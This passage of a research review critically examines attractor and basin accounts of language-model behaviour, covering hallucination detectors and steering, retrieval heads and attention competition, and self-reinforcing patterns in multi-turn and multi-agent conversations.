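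Akarlar reports controls only for correcting wrong runs. None measure how often a right run turns wrong after an unrelated patch or a patch from another right run. The available baseline of 10.4% may also be too low by chance. In the initial sampling, 32% of the completions for the 27 mixed prompts were right and 55% were wrong, and even the eight prompts with the fewest right completions averaged 16% right.

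Another possible explanation for why corrections rarely work is that a wrong run already contains its first wrong token when the patch is applied. The patch changes one activation but leaves that token in the input, so a model that has begun to write "Yangon" has to contradict itself to reach the right answer. The error could therefore persist even if the activation is not in a basin.

This doesn't explain the asymmetry by itself, because a right run also contains its first right token and still often turns wrong. Together with the base rates, though, it accounts for most of the results. Akarlar acknowledges that the first differing token changes the input to all later steps. An experiment could separate the effects by swapping only that token and leaving the activations alone. If the answers changed just as often, an internal basin would add little to the explanation.

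Another part of the study used an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt to predict how often the model would hallucinate. The predictions had a correlation of 0.776 with the observed rates, but within single types of question the correlation was −0.05 for invented subjects, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for plain facts, none statistically significant. The probe had mostly learned to recognize the type of question, which may still be useful as a warning.

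### Basins around empty prompts

A third theory places the basin around the activations for prompts that contain almost no information, such as "Hello". *Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) averages the activations for about 1,000 such prompts and defines the basin as a ball around this average. An activation that enters the ball has supposedly lost the information about the question, and later layers keep it there.

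The proof of trapping assumes the attraction it is supposed to explain. It takes as given that each layer brings every activation in the ball closer to the next layer's average, shrinking the distance to at most $\alpha < 1$ times its previous value. It correctly follows that after $k$ layers, the distance is at most $\alpha^k$ times the original radius. With $\alpha = 0.9$, ten layers would reduce it to at most about 35% of that radius.

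Cherukuri and Varshney also try to derive the contraction from attention that spreads evenly over the text. They get $\alpha = c\,(1 + a + b)$, where $c$ is the factor by which normalization shrinks differences, and $a$ and $b$ limit how much attention and the feed-forward layer can stretch them. They argue that $\alpha$ can be below one because $c$ is below one and $a$ and $b$ are finite, but those conditions don't ensure it. With $c = 0.9$ and $a + b = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 1.35, and differences can grow.

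The theory also predicts that basins depend on the task. If a question has one right answer, hallucinations should collapse toward a point. If many answers are valid, as in summarizing, they should stay spread out, and common misconceptions should form several basins that overlap with true answers. To test this, the researchers compared each activation with the average for right answers and the average for hallucinations in labeled training examples. The table gives the AUROC of this detector at the best layer:

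| Model | HaluEval (one answer) | MuSiQue (one answer) | HaluEval summaries | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | – | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | – | – | 0.94 |

The four small models fit the prediction, but the two larger ones show the opposite pattern. The theorem about task complexity doesn't match the data either. Under the theorem, the spread of right answers divided by the spread of hallucinations is at least $C \log(|A| + 1)$, where $|A|$ is the number of valid answers. For a fixed $C$, this lower limit rises with the number of valid answers, but the measured ratio was highest for questions with one answer, at 1.8 to 10, and only 1.0 to 1.5 for summaries.

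Detectors may also score high on HaluEval because they recognize the style of the answers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) shows that choosing the shorter answer is right 95.9% of the time on this benchmark. People wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a classifier that only counts words can tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.966. Answering MuSiQue questions takes several steps of reasoning, so one model's perfect score at its first layer also suggests a superficial difference between right and wrong answers.

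Cherukuri and Varshney turn their theory into a steering method. It subtracts the average activation for hallucinations from the average for right answers, then adds a multiple of the result to the model's activation. A learned rule sets the strength according to how close the activation is to the basin and whether it is moving closer. In principle, this leaves most right answers unchanged. The direction is a standard difference of averages, so only the rule for the strength comes from the basin view. Comparing the rule with a constant strength would show whether it helps.

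They report that steering lowers the probability of hallucination, and that pushing activations the other way raises it more than pushing them in a random direction does. But this probability comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the same two groups of activations, so moving an activation toward one group's average naturally makes the classifier assign it to that group. The tests that changed activations during generation used five prompts. It would be more convincing to check whether the generated text is true on many more prompts.

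### Where an activation lies and how it moves

A detector can read where an activation lies or how it changes between layers, and neither requires a claim about attractors. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* compares the two on reasoning benchmarks. For each question, a program passes every candidate answer through the model and selects the one with the best detector score. Its detector combines three parts:

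- motion, a small recurrent network that reads the difference between activations at successive layers;
- region, which assigns the last token's activations at six layers to one of 128 learned cells;
- direction, a small network that reads where the answer's activations point at those six layers, ignoring their length.

The main comparison is with an ordinary linear probe on the best single layer. The team trained each detector on one benchmark and tested it on others, so that it could not succeed by learning one benchmark's style. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probe chose the right answer on 64.1% of questions from the other benchmarks. The detector using motion alone reached 63.2%, and the combination reached 75.2%.

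Motion did not reliably outperform the probe. Averaged over three training benchmarks, it was 2.7 points ahead in Llama-3.1-8B, level in Qwen2.5-14B and 2.5 points behind in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most of the improvement came from adding location. In a variant that scored each part separately on ARC-Challenge, accuracy was 59.4% with motion alone, 64.7% with region alone, 73.2% with direction alone and 75.1% with all three.

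The direction reader is a kind of probe that takes six layers and all the answer's tokens as input, instead of one layer. A fair comparison would give an ordinary probe the same input. The regions are just cells in a learned partition, and the experiments do not test whether activations move toward anything inside them.

Choosing the answer that the model finds most likely sometimes works better than any of these detectors. This method beat the combined detector by 5 to 14 points on three sets of factual completions, in which each wrong option changes one fact, but it was 18 points worse on the reasoning benchmarks.

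Three tests by Liang and colleagues and the reasoning study allow a direct comparison with probes:

| Test | Attractor or trajectory method | Its result | Ordinary probe | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented codes, AUROC | Geometric margin | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| 196 factual questions, AUROC | Geometric margin | 1.000 | 0.809 | 0.622 |
| TruthfulQA, AUROC | Geometric margin | 0.858 | 0.689 | 0.656 |
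| Reasoning benchmarks, right choices | Motion | 66.4% | 63.7% | 55.1% |
| Reasoning benchmarks, right choices | Motion, region and direction | 74.7% | 63.7% | 55.1% |

On the factual questions and TruthfulQA, the margin's centers depend on which test questions the model got right, so only the invented codes allow a reasonably fair comparison. Even there, the margin's small lead over the probe is fragile. When Liang and colleagues trained a new set of additions together with a self-monitoring network, the final-layer margin fell to 0.73, compared with the 0.98 they list for a probe. A few layers earlier, the margin reached 0.97.

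Methods that follow the path of an activation face a similar problem with new data. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) looks for the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. Its detector beats probes and entropy on the kind of data it was trained on. One version needs labels for the reasoning it examines, which a user would not have. The version that works without labels performs far worse on unfamiliar data.

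Methods that use plain directions in activation space also get modest results. *Do Hidden States Know More* is a useful comparison because its method needs only 50 labeled examples and one dot product per answer.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.693 for this direction on ARC-Challenge answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to the answer.

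Testing whether the change in activations between layers helps detect hallucinations requires comparing detectors that use the same layers. *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of 20 hallucination detectors, does this by pairing a detector that uses the differences between activations at several layers with one that uses the activations themselves. The same control would be useful for attractor-based detectors, because a probe with access to the same layers could perform as well without assuming anything about basins.

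## Attention heads that copy from the context

A language model can often find an answer in its prompt, for example in an attached contract or an earlier message, and copy it instead of recalling it from its weights. Researchers have traced much of this ability to a small share of attention heads, called retrieval heads. These heads are good for testing the memory view of attention in trained language models, because each one compares a query with the keys of thousands of earlier tokens and returns the values of the best matches. In this view, the query is the state. A head performs the lookup only once for each token the model writes.

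### How to find a head that copies

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text and asks a question about it. In one example, the needle was that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco. The researchers chose needles that a model could not guess from its own knowledge, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

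While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if it gives its largest attention weight to a token inside the needle, and if that token is the one the model is writing. The copy score is the share of the needle's tokens for which the head gets credit:

$$\text{copy score} = \frac{|g \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g$ is the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies four tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.4. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was at least 0.1.

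Only about 3% to 6% of the heads in the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models reached this threshold, and roughly half to three quarters scored exactly zero. Training a model further on long texts or conversations hardly changed which heads did the copying.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the heads matter by masking them, which means removing their output while the model runs. Every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test with about 50 of these heads masked, while masking randomly chosen heads had a much smaller effect. Masking only the strongest heads made models leave out details, such as the name of the park. Masking more of them led to fluent but invented answers. In Mistral-7B, masking also hurt step-by-step reasoning, which requires the model to look back at the question, but it had little effect when the model answered directly from what it had learned.

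Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found that masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B lowered recall of a random passphrase from 100% to zero, while masking 87 other heads left recall unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 58 retrieval heads lowered recall only to 58%, so either other heads can do some of the retrieval or the detector missed some retrieval heads.

### Retrieval heads and induction heads

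Researchers already knew of another kind of head that copies, the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Dolores Park" and the word "Dolores" appears again, an induction head attends to "Park", the token that followed "Dolores" the first time. According to Bayram, a repeated token triggers copying in an induction head, whereas a retrieval head copies from a distant passage because that passage answers a question.

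The copy score does not separate these two behaviors well. After the model writes "Dolores", an induction head attends to "Park" in the needle. The model then writes "Park", so the head gets credit. In a needle of ten different tokens, a pure induction head could get credit for all but the first and score 0.9. The first token is more informative because the model has to locate it from the question.

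*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by selecting heads that attend to the answer while the model reads the question by itself. Even these heads worked by matching tokens, and in Llama and Mistral they resembled induction heads. The two groups therefore seem to overlap, at least in some models.

### Different detectors select different heads

Counting exact copies can miss heads that locate relevant text without repeating it. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention each head sends from the words of a question to the passages that contain the answer. They selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B using only 70 questions about long chat histories. Masking the top 32 heads by this measure caused almost complete failure on the needle test, while masking the 32 heads with the highest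 copy scores did much less damage. The two sets shared only eight heads.

Other comparisons show similar disagreement. For the same model, none of the top eight heads selected in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) were among the top eight by copy score. When Bayram applied two detectors to Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads selected by either detector were selected by both.

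The heads that copy also change as the model generates text. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying criterion separately to each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads met it at a typical step, but 238 met it at least once. The paper also compared the heads that met it at each step with the 20 that copy most often overall. The average overlap, defined as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, was 0.35. At a step with 13 copying heads, this means that eight or nine are among the usual 20 and the rest are heads that copy less often.

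Masking the heads that were active at each step reduced accuracy far more than masking the same number of usual heads. Some of this difference follows from the method, since Lin and colleagues chose which heads to mask by first running each step to see which ones attended to the right token. The criterion is also all-or-nothing, so a head stops qualifying if its largest weight moves from the needle to another token, even if the weights hardly change. Still, the results suggest that "retrieval head" better describes what a head does in a given situation than a fixed type of component.

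### What retrieval heads are good for

The heads have become useful tools despite this uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues used their selected heads as a search engine that ranks passages by the attention they receive from the question. They compared it with attention averaged over all heads, keyword search and two dense retrievers, which are separate models that turn texts into vectors for comparison. The table shows the percentage of relevant passages each method found with Llama-3.1-8B:

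| Method | Chat histories, top 10 passages | Books, top 5 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 91.8 | 97.0 |
| All heads | 85.3 | 95.4 |
| Better of the two dense retrievers | 79.2 | 90.0 |
| Keyword search | 67.5 | 83.7 |

Selecting heads clearly helps on the chat histories. It helps less on the books, but Zhang and colleagues chose these heads using chat histories, so the gain on the books shows that the selection carries over to another task.

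HeadMem uses a similar idea to save memory. A model normally keeps the keys and values of every head for every token it has read. Ma and colleagues store only compressed keys for 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which takes about 290 times less space. For each question, these heads select 2,048 tokens for the model to read again. With texts of 128,000 tokens, the selection contained the answer to 80.9% of development questions, compared with 69.3% for keyword search.

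Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, generated one answer with the normal model and another with its retrieval heads masked, then trained the model to prefer the first. On HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's average score with 128,000 tokens rose from 46.40 to 48.68. When they created the training pairs by masking the same number of non-retrieval heads, the score rose to 47.19, so about a third of the gain did not depend on choosing retrieval heads. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 44.73 to 45.62, slightly less than with randomly chosen heads. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads.

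### How distractors take attention from the needle

None of these methods depends on associative-memory theory, but the theory does predict what should limit retrieval: how well the needle's key stands out from the others, how sharp the softmax is and how many dimensions a head has. The first two limits appear in a short calculation. Suppose that $N$ distractor tokens all have the same score and that the needle's score is higher by $g$. The needle then receives the weight

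$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + N e^{s-g}} = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-g}}$$

For 100,000 distractors, the weight depends on the score advantage as follows:

| Score advantage $g$ | Weight on the needle |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0.92 |

The needle receives half of the attention when $g = \ln N$, which is about 11.5 here. If the text becomes ten times longer, the advantage must grow by about 2.3 to keep that weight. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this logarithmic requirement for attention, and *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for a Hopfield-style memory. Both results follow from softmax, and the weight can be calculated without an energy function.

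Retrieval can succeed even when the needle's weight is low. At $g = 8$, the distractors receive 97% of the attention, but each one has a weight of only about 0.00001. If their value vectors have length one and point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a weighted sum of length about 0.003. The needle contributes ten times as much. Distractors do more harm if their values all point toward the same wrong answer or if a few of them score nearly as high as the needle.

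Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured actual score advantages in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The passage with the answer led repeated filler sentences by about 7 to 10, but it led misleading passages on the same topic by only 2 to 3. Their formula for the passage's total attention treats it as a single token, which makes the weight too low. For passages of equal length, $N$ should be the number of competing passages, or about 1,000 in a text of 128,000 tokens. With advantages of 8 and 2.5, the correct passage then receives:

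- 0.74 of the attention if all the distractors are filler;
- 0.10 if a tenth of them are misleading;
- 0.01 if all of them are misleading.

Most of the loss came from the first tenth of the distractors, and accuracy often followed a similar pattern. On one set of questions, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in accuracy occurred when misleading passages made up the first 10% of the distractors.

Another of their experiments fits the formula less well. They removed random passages from a text but left about 26,000 tokens of misleading ones. The formula predicts little improvement if random passages compete weakly. But shortening the text from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens helped about as much as removing misleading passages. Random passages may compete more strongly than filler does, or long texts may cause problems that the formula leaves out.

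Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the effects of context length and competing statements separately in smaller models. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and later asked for that code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. When statements of the same form replaced the neutral text at the same length, accuracy fell to 11–21%. Nearly all of the measured damage came from statements that gave the river a different code, rather than from statements about other things.

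Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a prompt gives two codes for the river and no reason to prefer either, a model can do no better than assign each a probability of one half, which loses 0.69 nats of log-probability. But in prompts of 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse than an even split. It lost 1.37 nats on average with one rival code and 3.26 with five, where an even split would lose 1.79.

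Across 126,473 trials with five models, the attention remaining on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in this loss, while text length explained 2% to 8%. This supports the prediction that competition limits retrieval, but Liu measured attention without changing it, and attention explained at most 10% of the variation when no rival code was present.

### Does sharper attention help?

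The sharpness prediction is easy to test by multiplying all attention scores by a constant while the model runs. Multiplying them by 1.5 raises a score advantage from 8 to 12, which increases the needle's weight in the first table from 0.03 to 0.62.

Sharpening attention has had mixed results. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), it improved retrieval in texts longer than those used in training. But Gao and colleagues found that even a slight sharpening, dividing the attention scores by 0.9, lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B for every mix of distractors they tested. They suggest that the rest of the network had adapted to the original sharpness. Changing every head also affects the heads that average over many tokens.

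A selective method avoids some of this problem. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a long list of connections and asked it to follow a path one step at a time. With longer lists, single-step accuracy fell from over 90% to about 20%. The retrieval heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5% at most steps, but its share of attention fell sharply. The formula predicts this if $g$ stays the same while $N$ grows. At $g = 8$, going from 1,000 to 100,000 distractors reduces the needle's weight from 0.75 to 0.03, although it still has the highest score.

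Before the model writes each token, Ye and colleagues' method identifies the earlier tokens that the retrieval heads favor and adds a constant to those tokens' scores in every head. If this constant is $\ln 10$ and the heads select only the needle, the needle's weight rises from 0.03 to 0.23. They report relative improvements of up to 25% on difficult tasks with 128,000 tokens. Bansal and colleagues instead briefly train only the query matrices on the text in the prompt, which raised Qwen3-4B's average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two benchmarks. Both results support the idea that low attention causes some retrieval failures. The methods succeed by making the relevant tokens stand out rather than sharpening everything equally.

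### Position encoding and wider heads

A head's query must also still match the key of a distant token. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, while the slowest barely rotates. Fast pairs help a head distinguish between short distances, but they make the match between a query and a key change quickly with distance.

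Bayram set some of these entries to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2-7B. Removing the slowest 32 of the 128 entries reduced recall from 100% to 17.5%, whereas removing 32 random entries left it at 98%. With this model's settings, the slow entries rotate by at most about 12 degrees over the 4,096-token test, so they can signal a match at almost any distance. Removing only 16 slow entries lowered recall to 88.5% and hardly changed the model's predictions of ordinary text. The same removal had no effect in other heads of the same layers. The effect in retrieval heads had the same direction in all five models tested. This result is also consistent with HeadMem, which compares queries and keys before the rotation and still finds the right passages.

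Associative-memory theory also predicts that wider heads retrieve better. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the largest of $N$ such products is about $\sqrt{2 \ln N / d}$. With 100,000 random keys, the best wrong match scores about 0.42 in 128 dimensions but only 0.21 in 512, compared with 1 for a perfect match. Real keys are not random, but *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument that retrieval fails because the strongest competing score rises as the text gets longer.

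Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models that differed only in how they divided their attention between heads. Models with wider heads had fewer of them, so the total number of parameters stayed the same. The team also trained two smaller models in which only the queries and keys or only the values were wide, which required slightly more parameters. The table gives average retrieval scores out of 100 for texts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, with the standard deviation over three training runs for the smaller models:

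| Query and key width | Value width | 0.6 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 31.3 ± 7.8 | 35.9 |
| 256 | 256 | 35.5 ± 3.6 | 36.7 |
| 512 | 512 | 41.2 ± 5.9 | 50.9 |
| 512 | 128 | 37.8 ± 4.2 | – |
| 128 | 512 | 31.3 ± 2.6 | – |

Widening the queries and keys helped, but widening only the values did not. The theory would predict this, since the keys determine whether the head finds the right token. However, the smaller models' results varied considerably between runs, and each larger model had only one run.

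Further tests make it less likely that better separation between keys is the whole explanation. Heads of width 256 and 512 concentrated their attention about equally, but the wider ones retrieved better. When Tokui and colleagues froze the attention matrices and trained the smaller models on long texts, the score still rose by 7.4 points at width 512 and by 4.0 at width 256, but did not improve at width 128. Wider heads therefore seem to help the rest of the network adapt to long texts. The smaller models had about six to eight retrieval heads at every width, so those with wider heads devoted a larger share of their attention parameters to retrieval.

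### What the memory theory adds

The strongest support for associative-memory theory comes from the competition experiments, which changed the distractors in trained models and found that close rivals do far more damage than neutral text. The sharpness tests also intervened directly, but their results favor raising selected scores over the simple prediction that sharper attention is better. The results on head width and rotary encoding also come from controlled experiments, but these were not designed to test the theory, which fits their results only after the fact.

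The theory's main contribution so far is to connect the problems of longer texts, similar passages and narrow heads, which can all reduce the gap between the needle's score and those of its competitors. But researchers did not use an energy function to find retrieval heads or to turn them into search tools. Wu and colleagues discovered the heads by counting copied tokens, and later detectors use attention weights, which any transformer computes.

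An attention head can copy a token from the context without an attractor. It only has to match its query to the right key once and return the corresponding value, which makes the copied token more likely.

A real attractor could still exist over generated tokens, where each copied word helps the model find the next one. The word-replacement test for memorized passages could also be used to look for it. The masking experiments cannot replace this test because they remove the copying heads instead of disturbing the text those heads copy.

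## Conversations that settle into the same patterns

A chatbot's replies become part of its input, so a long conversation is a loop even though a single pass through the model is not. The state is the transcript so far, and each step uses the same weights to add one turn. At temperature zero, the opening text in principle determines everything that follows.

Some loops of this kind have an attractor in nearly the classical sense. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model paraphrased a text, then repeatedly paraphrased its own output, and settled into alternating between two versions. The system can return to an earlier state because each version replaces the last.

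The sampling program normally picks tokens at random, so the model gives a probability $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)$ for each possible next transcript $x_{t+1}$, given the current one $x_t$. An ordinary transcript only grows, so it never returns to an earlier state. An attractor therefore has to be a set of transcripts that conversations often enter and rarely leave, such as all those that have turned to a certain theme.

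Suppose an ordinary conversation has a 5% chance of entering a pattern at each turn, and a conversation in the pattern has a 1% chance of leaving. After 20 turns, 59% of conversations are in the pattern. After 50 turns the share is 80%, and it levels off at 83%. The share therefore depends on how long the conversations run, and it doesn't measure how stable the pattern is. If the chances of entering and leaving are both 5%, or both 0.5%, the share levels off at 50%, but the average stay is 20 turns in the first case and 200 in the second.

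### "Spiritual bliss" in Claude

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the company's tests of the model. Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other without a set task. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a tiny vocabulary. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The system card also reports that the model entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave it a specific task or role.

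In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman says that conversations between copies of Claude, especially Opus, end in bliss by default unless the prompt steers them elsewhere. The copies discuss a topic until they reach a natural stopping point, then thank each other and keep talking. A human user would probably have stopped or changed the subject.

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Alexander (2025) suggests that training Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious gave it a slight bias toward such themes, which grows when two copies respond to each other. If the bias grew 10% each turn, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. This would explain how a small bias can take over a conversation, but not why the conversation would then stay in one place, since growth alone would keep moving it away from where it started.

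In later Claude models, the result depended on the set-up. Anthropic repeated the two-copy test on models up to Claude Fable 5.1, and the behavior seemed to fade. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, also tested monologues, in which a single copy continues by itself. Opus 4.5 showed the behavior in 5% of two-copy conversations but in 98% of monologues. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 also showed it more often in monologues, as did Opus 4.7 to some degree.

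The behavior also became rarer in monologues, with rates of 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8. But Korpman could still elicit it with other kinds of monologue, including one that gave the model a list of topics to choose from. A low rate in one test therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the tendency.

Opus 4.5 has the same weights in both tests, so the difference must come from the loop around it. Referring to "the model's attractor" is therefore misleading without specifying who speaks, what the prompt contains and how long the loop runs. A rate of 98% is strong evidence that this set-up leads to the behavior, but we can't infer from it whether a monologue would return to the behavior after an interruption.

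### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping looked for endpoints that depend on the model rather than the topic. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. In self-play, two copies of the same model argued opposite sides of a claim. In mixed-play, the speakers were different models.

A separate small model turned each response into an embedding, a vector of 384 numbers representing its meaning. The researchers subtracted the average embedding of all responses on the same topic to remove the topic's effect, then compared the final responses. In a two-dimensional plot, the self-play debates started close together and moved toward different regions for different models. The pattern also appeared when both speakers had the neutral role of "discussant", and three repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions.

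The main numerical evidence for separate basins is weaker than it looks. The researchers scored each model by taking the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model, then dividing by the spread of its own endpoints. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models in this comparison scored above 1. But the score cannot fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points always includes the spread of the first set. Two models with exactly the same endpoints would score 2.

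Subtracting 1 gives a more useful ratio, which the paper's appendix also reports. It compares how far the other model's endpoints and the model's own endpoints lie from the model's center. The table also shows whether the endpoints for different topics became more alike between the first turn and the last:

| Model | Separation ratio | Did topics become more alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 3.08 | Yes |
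| Qwen 3.5 | 1.39 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku | 1.31 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.05 | Yes |
| Claude Opus (10 turns) | 0.84 | No |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.81 | No |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.55 | No |
| Nemotron | 0.50 | No |

For four models, the nearest rival's endpoints were closer to the center than the model's own. Only three models showed the narrowing across topics that we would expect if different starting points led to the same place. The experiment is therefore better evidence for recognizable habits of debate than for basins of attraction.

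The models have quite different habits. Another language model scored each turn from 0 to 1 on eight traits. Claude Haiku averaged 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement, while Grok scored 0.12.

The distance between the two models' final responses was on average 24% smaller in mixed-play than in self-play. It was 68% smaller for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, but slightly larger for Grok with Gemini Flash. To see which model moved, the researchers measured how far each one moved along the line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means reaching the partner's endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27.

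These figures need a baseline, because some apparent movement toward the partner occurs by chance. If a model's self-play run ended unusually far from its partner's, a fresh run would tend to end closer, whoever the partner was. The traits are better evidence of influence, since models that debated Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation than they did in self-play. The models also did not only move toward each other. They moved in other directions by about 0.8 of the distance between the two self-play endpoints.

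Models can also still disagree when their responses have similar embeddings. In a questionnaire after each turn, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models usually moved toward neutral views, and some GPT models assigned to oppose became supportive. Grok kept a strong position even when the embeddings of its responses became similar to its partner's.

### A thousand rounds without a topic

Twenty turns may be too few for a conversation to settle. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran much longer conversations in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, using three copies of a model with no topic, task or roles. The prompt told each copy that it existed in an infinite space without rules and could take any action. The team ran three simulations of 1,000 rounds for each of five models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Terra.

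By "semantic collapse" they mean that the range of meanings stays narrow while the vocabulary keeps growing. This is unrelated to the clustering of token vectors across layers. They embedded the text from every ten rounds and measured:

- how far it had moved from the first ten rounds;
- how far it had moved since the previous ten;
- how much it differed from other runs of the same model;
- how varied the individual messages were, using a measure called the Vendi score.

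The conversations moved away from their starting point at first and then levelled off. Over the last 500 rounds, their average cosine distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. The embeddings seem to capture real differences in meaning. Two other language models rated the similarity of 200 pairs of excerpts without access to the distances, and their ratings correlated with the distances at −0.86 and −0.72.

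Human discussions on Reddit were more varied than model-written text of the same length on the same topics. Their distance from the starting point was 0.14 greater, and their normalized Vendi score was 0.31 higher. The models' Vendi score fell by only 0.02 between the early and late parts of the long simulations. The two analyses divided the text differently, but they suggest that most of the gap between human and model text existed from the start.

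The team then tried thirteen kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. Some changed the set-up, such as the temperature, reply length, prompts, memory, number of copies or the software connecting them. Others mixed different models, used versions with fewer safety restrictions, reduced the tendency to agree, or trained a model to produce more varied text. None reliably widened exploration while keeping it coherent.

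Vocabulary is a poor guide to how much a conversation has changed. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made Phi-4 use about 36 times as many different words, but the distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Much of the text had become gibberish, and long stretches of gibberish resemble one another. Training for variety increased the differences between runs, but only because each run repeated different nonsense.

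The failures are informative because the interventions were so different. But each condition usually had only three runs per model, and the team corrected strictly for multiple comparisons, so they could have missed modest improvements.

It is also unclear whether the conversations settled into an attractor or never moved far from where they started. The same instruction stayed in every copy's context for all 1,000 rounds and may have kept the conversations there. When the team sorted the text into clusters, runs often stayed in one cluster for long periods, but they followed no common sequence to a shared endpoint. A classifier could tell which model had written the late text, so the models did not converge on one style.

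Kong and colleagues draw an analogy between the pattern and a ball at the bottom of a well, which is pulled back by a force proportional to its displacement. Their experiments don't measure such a force. When they injected unrelated text every 30 rounds in GPT-4-mini, the semantic measures fluctuated without a lasting increase in diversity. A test of the analogy would vary the size of the disturbance and measure how quickly the conversation returned.

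### How much text does it take to redirect a loop?

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) comes closest to a proper basin test. The study injects text of different lengths into a loop, compares the loop with an undisturbed copy and checks whether the change lasts. It contains 37 experiments on GPT-4o mini, with some replication on GPT-4.1 nano.

Most loops ran for 30 steps under one of three update rules. An append loop adds each output to the end of the text. A replace loop keeps only the latest output. A dialog loop presents the history as a conversation. The main dose thresholds come from append loops in which the injected text was written to look like a natural continuation.

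To identify where a loop ended, Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters of the text and sorted the embeddings into clusters. An injection counted as raw switching if the disturbed run and its twin ended in different clusters. By this measure, injecting about 40 tokens, or two sentences, was enough to redirect half of the runs.

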